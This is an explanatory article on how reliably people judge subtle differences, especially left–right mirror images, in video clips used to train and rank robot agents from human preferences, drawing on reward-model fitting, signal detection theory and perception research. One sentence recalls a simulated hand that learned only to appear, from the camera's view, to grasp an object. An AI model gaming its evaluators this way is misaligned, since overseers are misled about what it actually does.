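# How reliably people judge fine behavioral differences in videos of agents

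## How people supervise agents by comparing videos

Engineers can train an agent, such as a robot, a simulated body or a game-playing program, without writing down exactly what it should do. They show a person, called the evaluator, two short videos, or clips, of the agent's behavior and ask which is better. The evaluator's answer, which can also be that the two are equal, is a preference label. The engineers fit a scoring rule to several hundred of these labels, and the agent then practices until its behavior scores well. Researchers use the same kind of comparison to rank finished robot controllers. In both uses, the result depends on what the evaluator notices.

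Suppose a two-armed robot stands at a workbench facing a mechanic. It must hand over a screwdriver with its left hand, because its right hand has to stay clean for the parts it handles next. In clip A it does so. In clip B it makes the same movement with its right arm, so A is better. Clip B shows mirror-image behavior, meaning the same behavior with left and right exchanged. To label the pair correctly, the evaluator has to make a laterality judgment, a decision about whether a limb, hand or turn is left or right. The camera faces the robot, so the robot's left hand appears on the right of the picture.

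### The training loop

Much of the later work on robots follows the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. First, the agent attempts the task many times, choosing its actions by a rule called its policy, and a program cuts the recordings into clips. Before training, the policy produces random actions, so the robot at the workbench would mostly flail.

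The program then chooses which pairs of clips to show. Christiano and colleagues fitted three scoring rules instead of one, drew ten times as many pairs as the evaluator would see, and kept the pairs on which the three rules disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made training worse on some tasks. A result in *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) may be one reason. It shows that scoring rules with equal, independent errors disagree more as the two clips get closer in return, which is the total reward a stretch of behavior earns. Choosing pairs by disagreement, which is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, therefore tends to select clips of nearly equal worth, and these often look alike too. The handover pair poses a different problem, because A and B look alike but differ a great deal in worth.

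The evaluator watches both clips and picks one, declares a tie, or answers "can't tell". From the labels the program fits a reward model, a function that scores behavior. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip A to clip B. R(A) is the sum of r̂(oₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t in clip A, where oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, aₜ is the action it takes, and r̂ is the reward model. R(B) is the same sum for clip B. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities of the two answers add up to one. The probability depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives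 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Fitting means adjusting r̂ until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that evaluators made. Each label adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the chosen clip. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 3.0 if it was only 5%. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, which brings the clips' sums of r̂ closer together. A "can't tell" is left out of the data. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the pair, so no predicted probability rises above 95%. This assumption accounts for slips of attention, but not for an evaluator who misreads the same kind of pair every time.

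In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, trains the policy to earn as much reward as possible from r̂. The improved policy behaves in new ways, the program cuts new clips, and the process repeats. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys.

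### From the backflip to the humanoid

In the best-known result of 2017, researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip without a reward function by comparing pairs of video clips. They answered about 900 queries in under an hour, which leaves less than four seconds on average for each pair of 1.5-second clips. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

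OpenAI described the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", which made it a favorable case for comparing videos. It is simple to judge because the whole body turns over in full view. In the handover, by contrast, "use the left hand" is easy to specify, but the evaluator may well misjudge which hand the agent used. Even in 2017, training on human comparisons had produced a simulated hand that only seemed, from the camera's position, to grasp an object.

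Other experiments in the same project used hired contractors, who took three to five seconds per query. With 700 human labels per task, agents performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as they did with the true reward. Contractors labeled six of these tasks, and one of the researchers labeled the other two. The researchers also tried a scripted labeler in place of a person, a program that picks the clip with the higher return under a known reward. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the scripted ones to equally efficient, and on one task they did better. The original reward functions penalized large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque, so the comparison covers goals that are visible on screen.

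The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. With very short clips, evaluators spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame.

The closest real case to the handover example is *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid robot to pick up a plate with one hand, pass it to the other and set it down. One expert compared 100 pairs of runs from this and two other tasks, side by side and from three viewpoints. The labels had a narrower use than in 2017. For each run, a model that reads images and text proposed twelve candidate sequences of rewards, and the researchers chose among them so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's preferences as possible. They then trained a reward model on the chosen sequences, without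 fitting the Bradley–Terry formula. After two rounds of further training, success on the plate task rose from 53% to 96%.

People also compare behavior to rank policies. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025) collected 8,749 comparisons from crowdworkers, who watched six robot policies attempt tasks in simulation, and used a Bradley–Terry model to give each policy a single ability score. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) gathered 612 blind comparisons at seven universities, where the evaluators ran the robots themselves and so judged live behavior. Computer animation researchers use similar surveys. In *VideoMDM* (2026), participants judged 20 pairs of generated human movements in two to four minutes, or six to twelve seconds a pair, and could replay the clips as often as they liked. For self-driving cars, *WOD-E2E* (2025) had trained raters score three possible trajectories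 in each scene on five dimensions, which yields ratings instead of preference labels.

Software now does some of this judging. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that score robot behavior with large pretrained models, and tests 27 automated judges on videos of real robots. The best judges ranked whole attempts well enough for selecting and filtering data. None indicated when the camera view needed to decide was missing, whereas the contractors in 2017 could choose "can't tell".

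### Four steps between the clip and the label

Suppose an evaluator watches A and B and marks B as better. The mistake could have arisen in several places.

The evaluator has to notice that the clips differ. Someone who watches the screwdriver for a second and a half may think the two handovers are identical. The evaluator also has to recognize what the difference is. Someone may notice that a different arm moves but mistake the arm on the left of the picture for the robot's left arm.

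Evaluators must also know that the difference matters. An evaluator may see that B uses the right hand but have been told only that the robot should hand over the tool smoothly, and B may be slightly smoother. Evaluators can learn much of what matters from written instructions. Contractors who judged Hopper in 2017 were told that moving to the right came first, that moving to the left was worse than standing still, and that height decided close cases. The expert who worked with Chen and colleagues looked for success at the task, cleaner grasps, smoother motion and safer contacts, so the choice of hand would count only if the task description mentioned it. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) object to asking only "which is better?" because, if one run is faster and the other safer, the evaluator must decide which quality counts for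 more. Their evaluators name the qualities that matter, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the two runs on each.

Evaluators can make mistakes when they report a judgment. In the 2017 interface, the left and right arrow keys selected a clip, the up key meant a tie and the down key meant "can't tell". An evaluator thinking "the left hand is correct" about clip A, playing on the right, could easily press the left arrow. The available answers also limit what evaluators can express. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is mainly about language models, describes scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. A scale with an even number of points doesn't allow a tie, and developers often reduce the grades to a binary choice before training.

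An evaluator may label B as better because they saw no difference and guessed, confused the two arms, did not know that the hand mattered, or pressed the wrong key. Each error produces the same label and shifts the reward model toward the right hand by the same amount, though the remedies differ. A slow-motion replay may help an evaluator who saw no difference, but it won't help one who did not know that the hand mattered.

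### Sensitivity, bias and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well an observer tells two things apart. The theory treats each viewing of a clip as giving the evaluator a number for how left-handed the handover looked, which can vary even when the clip is the same. Over many viewings, left-hand handovers produce one bell curve of numbers and right-hand handovers another. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the evaluator can only guess.

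One way to estimate d′ is to show an evaluator single clips and ask whether the robot used its left hand. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* contains a toy example about sentences, and the same numbers can be used for clips. If the evaluator answers "yes" to 20 of 25 left-hand clips, the hit rate H is 0.8. If they wrongly answer "yes" to 10 of 25 right-hand clips, the false-alarm rate F is 0.4. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so d′ is 0.842 − (−0.253), or 1.095.

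This evaluator was right on 35 of 50 clips, or 70%. A more cautious person with the same d′ might answer "yes" to only 33% of the left-hand clips and 6% of the right-hand ones, and would then be right about 63% of the time. The two are equally sensitive, but their scores differ because the percentage correct also depends on response bias, a tendency to favor one answer whatever the clip shows.

Showing two clips together removes the bias toward answering "yes" or "no", but other biases remain. An evaluator may favor the clip on one side of the screen, and some people tend to repeat their last answer. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* measures this tendency to repeat on a scale from 0 (always switching) to 1 (always repeating), where 0.5 means no bias.

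For an unbiased evaluator who must choose between one left-hand and one right-hand clip, d′ translates directly into accuracy. The evaluator compares two impressions and picks the clip that looked more left-handed. The difference between the impressions averages d′. Because each impression varies independently, with a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of √2. The evaluator is right whenever the difference comes out above zero, so

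proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. A d′ of 0.5 yields 64% correct, a d′ of 1 about 76%, and a d′ of 2 about 92%. If all 900 labels in a training run depended on a difference with d′ = 1, about 216 of them would be wrong.

This curve and the Bradley–Terry curve have nearly the same shape, and both turn a difference between clips into a probability. For d′ the difference is in how the clips look to the evaluator, while for Bradley–Terry it is in how much reward they earn. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to labels means treating an even split of opinion as a sign of equal reward, even if opinion split because nobody could tell the clips apart.

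A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference that an observer detects at a stated rate of success. When observers choose between two clips, researchers often set the rate at 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.95. Thresholds suit differences that vary by degree, such as how many centimeters short of the mechanic's palm the screwdriver stops. Whether a hand is left or right does not vary by degree, so for the handover researchers would have to vary something else, perhaps how long the hand stays in view, and find the point at which evaluators reach 75%. Evaluators can still do better than chance below the threshold, for example by scoring 64%.

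### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most projects have no answer key for their clips, so researchers often check whether evaluators agree with each other. A common measure of this inter-annotator agreement is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P̄ − P̄ₑ) / (1 − P̄ₑ)

P̄ is the average share of evaluator pairs who gave an item the same label, and P̄ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each label occurs. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

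Suppose five evaluators label 100 pairs like A and B, with the correct clip first in half of them. If all five mistake the arm on the left of the picture for the robot's left arm, they agree every time and kappa is 1, but every label is wrong. If instead each evaluator has a d′ of 1 and they make their mistakes independently, each is right 76% of the time, any two agree on about 64% of the pairs, and kappa is only about 0.27. A majority vote among these five would still be right on about 91% of the pairs. Voting can correct much of the independent error that lowers agreement, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Evaluators who watch from the same camera angle are likely to share mistakes.

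The same caution applies when people and software agree. In Jangir and colleagues' study, crowdworkers and an automated judge ranked the six robot policies in the same order. This is evidence that the two respond to similar things, but their rankings could still match if both overlooked which hand a robot used. Atreya and colleagues went further by comparing their crowd-sourced ranking with one based on running every policy on every task. Testing the accuracy of single labels requires a record that does not depend on what anyone saw, such as a simulator's log of which arm moved.

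## Why mirror images are confused

The two handover clips differ by a reflection, and people have unusual trouble telling a thing from its reflection, even with plain shapes on paper. Psychologists use the term "mirror-image equivalence" for the tendency to treat a thing and its left-right reflection as the same. They have studied it mainly with letters, drawings and photographs.

Mirror-image confusion is clearest in young children. In 1963 Rudel and Teuber showed children two cards, let them pick one, and told them after each choice whether it was correct. To pass, a child had to choose correctly nine times out of ten within 50 trials. When one card showed a vertical line and the other a horizontal line, 3-year-olds needed only 14 trials on average. None of the 3-year-olds passed when the two lines leaned 45 degrees to opposite sides. Many 6- to 8-year-olds still had difficulty, according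 to Corballis's 2018 review, *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*. Adults seldom fail such tasks, but they take longer to tell two pictures apart when one is the left-right reflection of the other than when one is the up-down reflection.

### The symmetry argument

Corballis traces the difficulty to the symmetry of the body and brain. A person, animal or machine that was perfectly symmetrical could not consistently give b and d different names. Suppose a person with a perfectly symmetrical body and brain reliably said "dee" on seeing a d and "bee" on seeing a b. A mirror reflection of the whole scene would turn the d into a b, but it would not change the person, whose two halves are mirror images, or the spoken word "dee". The same person would then say "dee" on seeing a b, which contradicts the assumption. For the same reason, a perfectly symmetrical person,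 animal or machine could not learn to call one of its hands "left".

A symmetrical child could still point to the round side of a letter. The child points right for a b, and the mirror image of that scene shows a child correctly pointing left for a d. Pointing works because the response is reflected along with the letter, whereas a name stays the same. A symmetrical animal could follow a winding trail without confusion for the same reason. The argument is therefore about attaching a fixed label to one of two mirror images, and a symmetrical person could still see both perfectly well.

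People can learn to read because nobody is perfectly symmetrical. Corballis points out that most people come close, and that left-right confusions are more frequent in people with a weaker hand preference. But the argument describes a perfectly symmetrical brain and predicts no error rates for real, slightly asymmetrical ones. It also doesn't explain why the confusion lasts so long in children, who see letters printed the correct way round every day.

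Corballis proposes that the brain restores symmetry when it forms memories. On this account, each half of the brain perceives a b correctly. As the brain stores the letter, nerve fibers that join mirror-image points in the two halves copy the memory across in reversed form, so the brain holds both a b and a d. Some of the evidence comes from pigeons that had learned to peck at a sloping line. They later pecked most at that slope and at its mirror image, but the preference for the mirror image disappeared after researchers cut the connections between the two halves of the brain. Results from cats and monkeys are more mixed. In several experiments, what an animal learned with one half of the brain did not reach the other half at all, although the theory predicts a reversed copy there. The copying mechanism is a conjecture, and the symmetry argument does not depend on it.

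### Mirror images in nature and in the brain

Outside human culture, treating mirror images alike is mostly an advantage. An animal that has seen a tiger from one side benefits from recognizing it from the other, because the tiger is equally dangerous facing either way. The exceptions that Corballis lists are nearly all human inventions, such as writing, spoken directions, and conventions for greeting, eating and driving. Telling which hand passes the screwdriver in the handover is a similar exception, since for most purposes passing it with either hand is the same act.

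Researchers have found traces of this equivalence in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that monkeys use to recognize objects. Some of its cells respond more similarly to left-right mirror images than to up-down ones. In infant monkeys, some cells already respond both to a face and to its reflection. Monkeys also appear to process faces in stages. One patch of cells responds to a face seen from a particular angle, another to that angle and its mirror image, and a third to almost any angle. Corballis suggests that mirror-image equivalence may be a step toward recognizing something from every side.

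Human brain scans show a similar order of processing. When volunteers saw two pictures in a row, an object-selective region responded the same way whether the second picture was identical to the first or its mirror image. An earlier visual region, in the lateral occipital sulcus, responded differently to the two. Studies of faces found the same pattern. Left-right information therefore reaches the brain, but the regions that recognize objects and faces make little use of it.

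Brain damage offers further evidence because it can remove one ability and spare another. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* (Harris, 2024) describes monkeys that became worse at recognizing objects but relatively better at telling mirror images apart after damage to the inferior temporal cortex. One human patient could not distinguish mirror images of objects she recognized but could distinguish those of objects she did not recognize. In both cases, recognition seems to have interfered with noticing the reflection. Other patients can name an object in any position but cannot tell which way up it is. Some of them can't tell mirror images apart either, while a few people have trouble only with mirror images. Harris concludes that the brain uses different mechanisms for reflections and rotations.

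### What learning to read changes

A reader of the Latin alphabet has to stop treating b and d as the same. Learning to read recruits the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the left half of the brain, to recognize written words. Activity there normally drops when a word or picture appears twice in a row. Corballis describes an experiment in which adult readers instead saw a word or picture followed by its mirror image. With pictures, activity also dropped, in a region close to the word form area, as if the second picture were a repeat. With words, it hardly dropped. The readers' brains thus distinguished mirrored words but still treated mirrored pictures as equivalent, so people who can tell b from d may still confuse a picture of a robot with its mirror image.

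There is some evidence that as children learn letters, they begin to register reflections even when the task doesn't require it. Fernandes, Leite and Kolinsky (2018) tested 46 preschoolers and first graders, aged 5 to 7, on letters and geometric shapes. When the children had to say whether two items had the same orientation, the first graders did better, and the preschoolers had the most difficulty with mirrored pairs. When the children had to compare shape and ignore orientation, the first graders were slower on mirrored pairs than on identical ones, and slower than the preschoolers.

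Children take years to learn to tell mirrored letters from normal ones automatically. Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo (2025), in *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students*, summarize earlier experiments in which a word was flashed too briefly for readers to notice, just before a word they had to recognize. For children in grades 2 to 4, a flashed word with one letter mirrored helped as much as the correctly printed word. By grade 5, this was no longer true of letters such as b and d, whose reflections are also letters. For letters such as f and r, whose reflections are not letters, the change came by the end of grade 6. Adults make the distinction automatically at this early stage of reading. Researchers disagree about what happens to the old habit of treating mirror images as the same. Corballis cites a study in which adults did worse when they had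 to treat mirror-image letters as different. The researchers concluded that expert readers never fully unlearn the habit and have to suppress it.

People who can't read, and readers of some scripts without mirrored letters, such as Tamil and Thai, are poor at telling mirror images apart, according to *The inhibition of mirror generalization of letters in school-aged children*. Evaluators who grew up with different scripts might therefore differ in how readily they notice a reflection, though this is a guess because it extends a finding about letters to robot arms.

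### Is it a failure to see?

Researchers disagree about whether the confusion is a failure of perception. The team that recorded from monkey cells linked the cells' responses to mirror-image confusion "as observed in perception". Corballis replies that the confusion is "almost certainly a matter of recognition rather than perception *per se*". The difference matters for preference labels because, if evaluators see a reflection but do not recognize or remember it, a better layout or question might be enough to prevent the confusion.

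Fischer and Luxembourger (2018), in a commentary on Corballis's paper, support this view with an experiment on children aged 5 to 6. One group of 143 children copied eight digits and wrote eight capital letters from dictation, all of which look different in a mirror. Another group of 156 copied the same letters and wrote the same digits from dictation. The children reversed about 0.4% of the characters they copied and more than 21% of those they wrote from memory. To copy the characters so accurately, they must have been able to see which way each one faced.

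The comparison is convincing evidence about vision, but copying is an easy test. A child who is copying a letter can look back at the model and knows that every stroke matters. The result shows that children can use a letter's orientation when the task calls for it, but not that they would notice a reversed letter without a reason to look.

The errors from dictation also followed a pattern. Combining several studies, Fischer and Luxembourger found that children reversed the digit 3 in 49.3% of cases but the digit 4 in only 11.8%, and the letter J in 47.9% but K in only 4.6%. People see 3 and J as facing left, and children who learn to write from left to right tend to reverse such characters so that they face right. When people don't remember which way something faces, they can fall back on a habit that many others may share.

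Experiments with briefly shown pictures also suggest that people work out what an object is before they work out how it is turned. Harris and colleagues showed adults two drawings, rotated by 90 or 180 degrees, for 70 milliseconds each. Participants reported the correct orientation for about 70% of the objects they recognized, but did no better than chance on those they failed to recognize. In many of the errors, they gave one object the orientation of the other. The experiments used rotations, and reflections may behave differently, but the results show how an observer can identify an object correctly and still misreport its orientation.

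Perception itself can fail in rare cases. Harris describes a woman called Davida, with no known brain lesion, who recognizes objects easily but sees high-contrast shapes change orientation rapidly as she looks at them. Her experience is very different from that of an ordinary adult who is slow to tell b from d.

### Looking at the target and missing it

Eye-tracking experiments have narrowed down when the confusion arises in adults. In the first of a series, 12 observers looked at six copies of an abstract shape arranged in a ring. Five copies, the distractors, had the same orientation. The sixth, the target, had a different orientation or was the distractors' mirror image. Observers had to find the target and report whether a small letter inside it was an x or an o. They had to look directly at the target to read the letter, so the eye tracker could record when they first did so and where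 they looked next.

The experimenters measured how much longer observers took when the distractors were mirror images of the target than they took on average with four other orientations. When both the target and the distractors changed from trial to trial, the extra time was 1,476 milliseconds. Only 193 milliseconds of this came before the observers' eyes reached the target, and the other 87% came afterwards. Observers looked at the target, moved on to other shapes and returned later, making on average three more of these extra looks than with other orientations. When the target stayed the same throughout, the extra time fell only to 1,333 milliseconds, a difference that could have been due to chance.

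A second experiment used one target throughout. When the distractors varied, observers identified a mirror target the first time they looked at it on 33% of trials, compared with 56% for the other orientations. They looked at three or more further shapes before answering on 38% of mirror trials, compared with 13% of the other trials. When the distractors also stayed the same for a whole block of trials, so that observers knew what to expect, the extra time needed for mirror targets fell from 743 to 440 milliseconds. It was smaller still in a fourth experiment, which used 13 new observers and a shape made of black squares.

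| Experiment and what changed between trials | Total mirror cost (ms) | Before the eyes reached the target (ms) | After (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1: target and distractors | 1,476 | 193 | 1,283 |
| 1: distractors only | 1,333 | 200 | 1,133 |
| 2: distractors only | 743 | 122 | 621 |
| 2: nothing | 440 | 152 | 287 |
| 4: distractors only, new shape | 331 | 184 | 147 |

The time needed to reach the target hardly varied, while the time spent after reaching it varied almost ninefold. Even with the same shapes, a fixed target and varying distractors, the total delay in the second experiment was little more than half that in the first. These results show that the delay exists, but its length may differ with other images.

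The third experiment, with 12 new observers, tested whether people had recognized the target but were slow to respond, letting their eyes wander in the meantime. At an unpredictable moment, numbered checkerboards covered all six shapes, and the observers had to say where the target was. Guessing would have been right 16.7% of the time. If the shapes were covered while observers were looking at the target or just afterwards, they were correct 90.6% of the time, and mirror targets were no harder than others. If they had already moved on to another shape, accuracy fell to 26.1% for mirror targets and 41.8% for the others. On trials where observers had looked at the target only once, accuracy was 20.7% for mirror targets, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and 39.6% for the others.

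Observers could therefore detect the difference while they were looking at the target, but often they did not, and once they had looked elsewhere they usually could not say where the target had been. The experimenters called this mirror blindness. They thought that part of it might be built into the visual system, because it persisted when observers knew exactly what to look for, and that part of it was open to change, because that knowledge reduced it. The name is a little strong, since observers kept searching until they found the target, and the effect was to add seconds to the search. Observers also failed to identify targets in the other orientations at first look on 44% of trials.

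### Remembering which way a picture faced

Evaluators who watch clips one after the other have to compare the second with their memory of the first. People remember pictures very well. Standing, Conezio and Haber (1970), in *Perception and memory for pictures*, showed people 2,560 photographs for ten seconds each, then showed them pairs of pictures and asked which one they had seen before. Participants chose correctly more than 90% of the time, even after up to three days. Cutting the viewing time to one second per picture had little effect on accuracy.

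The same study produced two results about orientation, which later summaries tend to conflate. Reversing the pictures left to right did not appreciably impair people's ability to recognize them. In a separate variant of the experiment, people learned the orientation of the pictures, although not as well as they learned which pictures they had seen. Corballis mentions only the recognition result, as an example of people taking mirror images to be the same. But a person can recognize a reversed photograph of a street and still know that it is reversed.

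Kraft and Jenkins report in *Memory for lateral orientation of slides in picture stories* that participants in the 1970 study remembered orientation well above chance after 30 minutes but close to chance after 24 hours, although they still recognized the pictures. Reversal may also affect recognition when the test is more demanding. Srinivas notes that left-right reversal does not affect performance on implicit memory tests, which measure the influence of earlier exposure without asking people to remember it, but worsens performance on explicit tests.

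Bartlett, Gernsbacher and Till (1987), in *Remembering Left-Right Orientation of Pictures*, asked people whether a picture had the same orientation as before. People classified identical copies more accurately than reversed ones, and a general bias toward answering "same" could not explain the gap. Showing a picture twice instead of once mainly improved correct "same" answers, while waiting a week instead of three hours mainly affected correct "different" answers. Bartlett and colleagues proposed that people answer "same" when a picture feels strongly familiar, but that to answer "different" they use a separate process, in which they recall the earlier picture and inspect it. A reversed picture also feels familiar, so people who rely on that feeling will tend to miss the reversal.

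Orientation is much easier to remember when it belongs to a story. Kraft and Jenkins photographed people learning to skate, loading a box into a car and having a snowball fight. They showed 60 students 30 of these slides for five seconds each, without mentioning a test, and later asked whether each slide faced the same way as before. Students who had seen every slide in its true orientation, which kept the movement consistent through each story, were right 94% of the time. Those who had seen a random half of the slides reversed were right 66% of the time. Showing the slides in the correct order made no significant difference. Warning another group about the test did not help either. They were right 67% of the time, compared with 64% for students who had no warning.

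In a further experiment, Kraft and Jenkins added slides that fitted the stories but that the students had never seen. The students judged which way these should face about as accurately as they judged the originals. They had evidently remembered which way the action went and inferred each slide's orientation from that. Kraft and Jenkins concluded that people remember orientation when reversing it would change the event as they understand it, and tend to forget it otherwise.

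Shorter gaps between images do not remove the problem. In *Challenging Cognitive Control by Mirrored Stimuli in Working Memory Matching* (Wirth and Gaschler, 2017), students saw unfamiliar Japanese characters one at a time, for up to 2.5 seconds each, with no pause in between. They pressed one key if a character exactly repeated the previous one and another if it did not. Across 20 students, the error rate was 3.7% when the characters were unrelated, 6.8% when the second was an up-down reflection of the first, and 11.3% when it was a left-right reflection. The error rate was highest for exact repeats, at 15.9%, perhaps because these made up only a sixth of the trials and students had come to expect a change. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 for telling a left-right reflection from a repeat and 2.8 for telling an unrelated character from a repeat. In a second experiment, left-right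 and up-down reflections slowed students by similar amounts, so the special difficulty of left-right reflection may depend on the images used.

### What to expect when the images move

These results come from still images, so applying them to clips of agents is an inference. Movement might make a reflection more obvious by giving it a direction, or less obvious by drawing attention to the action itself.

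When clips A and B play side by side, the evaluator has little to remember because both stay in view. The children's near-perfect copying suggests that an evaluator who knows to check which arm moves will usually notice the difference. One who hasn't been told to check this may look at both clips and see the same handover twice, as observers in the search experiments looked at the target and moved on. Delays of a third of a second to a second and a half would also matter to contractors who spend only a few seconds on each pair.

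If two clips are exact mirror images, a screen that shows them side by side is itself symmetrical, like the letter pair "bd". By the symmetry argument, a perfectly symmetrical evaluator could report that the clips differ, because that answer remains correct in a mirror, but could never pick one of them, because nothing would favor the left clip over the right. Real evaluators and real workshops are asymmetrical enough to make a choice possible, but an evaluator who notices that A and B differ must still work out which of them shows the left hand.

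When the clips play one after the other, the evaluator's most likely mistake is to think B repeats A and mark the two as equal. Many such ties would favor a reward model that ignores reflection. This mistake should be less likely when left and right change the course of the action, such as when a robot walks to one side of the room or the other. In the handover, the screwdriver reaches the mechanic either way, so Kraft and Jenkins would expect people to forget which hand passed it. If the results of Bartlett and colleagues carry over, playing clip A twice before clip B might not help much, because repetition mainly helped people recognize exact copies. Showing both clips on the screen together should help more, because the evaluator can then look from one arm to the other.

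## Telling left from right on a moving body

Researchers separate two ways of telling left from right. Egocentric discrimination means judging from one's own viewpoint, and allocentric discrimination means judging on another body or in an unusual position. Constant and Mellet (2018), in *The Impact of Handedness, Sex, and Cognitive Abilities on Left–Right Discrimination*, describe the allocentric kind as the egocentric ability combined with mental rotation, which is imagining something turned.

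To identify the left arm of the robot in the handover, the evaluator works out which way the robot faces, imagines turning to face the same way, and applies the label "left" to the arm now on their left. Some people may skip the imagined turn and use a rule such as "if it faces me, swap the sides". Earlier studies found no link between people's scores on a mental rotation test and their left–right performance, which fits that possibility. A mistake at any step swaps the two arms, so we can't tell from the label which step failed.

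Tagami and Imaizumi (2021), in *Visual and Verbal Processes in Right-Left Confusion*, looked for such steps in everyday experience. Questionnaire answers from 98 right-handed women at Japanese universities fell into three groups: turning words into directions, turning directions into words, and mental rotation. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated their difficulty at 1.94 for following instructions such as raising the right hand, and at 2.52 for situations that require rotation, such as judging the hands of a person facing them. The division is tentative because the group for turning directions into words rested on a single question. In a second study, 38 of the women named the direction of arrows, which needs no rotation. They took only about 4% longer to name left and right than up and down, so attaching the word seems to add little difficulty when the direction is plain.

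### Pictures of hands and bodies

In *Visual Hand Recognition in Hand Laterality and Self-Other Discrimination Tasks*, Kuroki and Fukui (2020) photographed the backs of students' hands and, a week later, showed each student pictures of their own hands and other people's. The hands appeared either upright, as people see their own, or upside down, as they see the hands of someone sitting opposite. Each student pressed a left or right foot pedal 180 times to say which hand it was, and the students were correct 96.2% of the time. Turning the picture upside down doubled the error rate, from about 2.5% to about 5%, and added about a quarter of a second to each response. These figures leave out six of the 36 students, whom Kuroki and Fukui excluded because their accuracy or speed was far from the average. This may have removed some of the people who confuse left and right most.

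The Bergen Left–Right Discrimination Test uses line drawings of a whole body seen from the front or from behind. One hand is colored red, and neither, one or both arms cross the middle of the body. A face or a black head shows which way the figure is turned, so people don't have to work that out themselves. Constant and Mellet gave 66 people 96 of these drawings, each with a letter for "left" or "right" underneath, and asked whether the letter matched the red hand. Women made errors on 4% of the drawings and men on 2.6%. Responses took 2.46 seconds for front views and 2.37 seconds for back views, and each additional crossed arm slowed people down.

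People made more errors on a faster version of the task. In *Distinguishing left from right*, van der Ham, Dijkerman and van Stralen (2021) asked 229 people, mainly university students, to say "left" or "right" aloud for each of 60 drawings, as quickly and accurately as they could.

| Drawing | Side of the picture where the figure's left hand appears | Women correct | Men correct |
|---|---|---:|---:|
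| From behind, arms uncrossed | left | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| From behind, arms crossed | right | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| From the front, arms crossed | left | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| From the front, arms uncrossed | right | 87.3% | 89.5% |

The last row matches the handover filmed from the front. For an unbiased person naming the hand in one drawing at a time, 88% correct means a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4, and 95% means about 3.3. People can tell the hands apart in both views, but they make roughly twice as many mistakes when an ordinary figure faces them. Speed may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since these participants answered in 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, about a second sooner than Constant and Mellet's. The tasks also differed, since one involved checking a letter and the other producing a word.

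In a further experiment, van der Ham and colleagues had 99 of the participants cross their own arms or hide them under a cloth. Neither affected accuracy. The participants apparently compared the drawing with a stored idea of how a body is laid out, rather than with the current position of their own hands. Experiments that show single hands at many angles have found that the viewer's posture matters, so this result may apply only to simpler pictures.

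### Where the 15% figure comes from

In a questionnaire from the same study by van der Ham and colleagues, 59 of 404 people (14.6%) rated their ability to identify left and right at 5 or lower on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a failing mark in Dutch schools. The respondents were aged 5 to 69 and were recruited at a cultural festival, a science museum and a university laboratory. Popular accounts often cite this result as showing that about 15% of people confuse left and right, but it measures how people rated themselves, not how often they make mistakes. The share with a failing mark rose to 18.6% when the question was about speed, and to 28.7% when it was about the left and right of a person facing them, which is the evaluator's task in the front view.

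*Understanding never events* (Thaler, Parschau and colleagues, 2026) gives this number differently, as 14.2%, and describes it as the share of people who frequently confuse left and right, although the questionnaire did not ask about frequency. Wording the question differently produces very different results. In 1973 Wolf surveyed 790 physicians and their spouses, and 17.5% of the women and 8.8% of the men reported at least frequent problems identifying left and right quickly. Lauren Harris and Steven Gitterman asked 364 university faculty members in 1978 whether they had difficulty at least occasionally, and 44.7% of the women and 15.8% of the men said they did.

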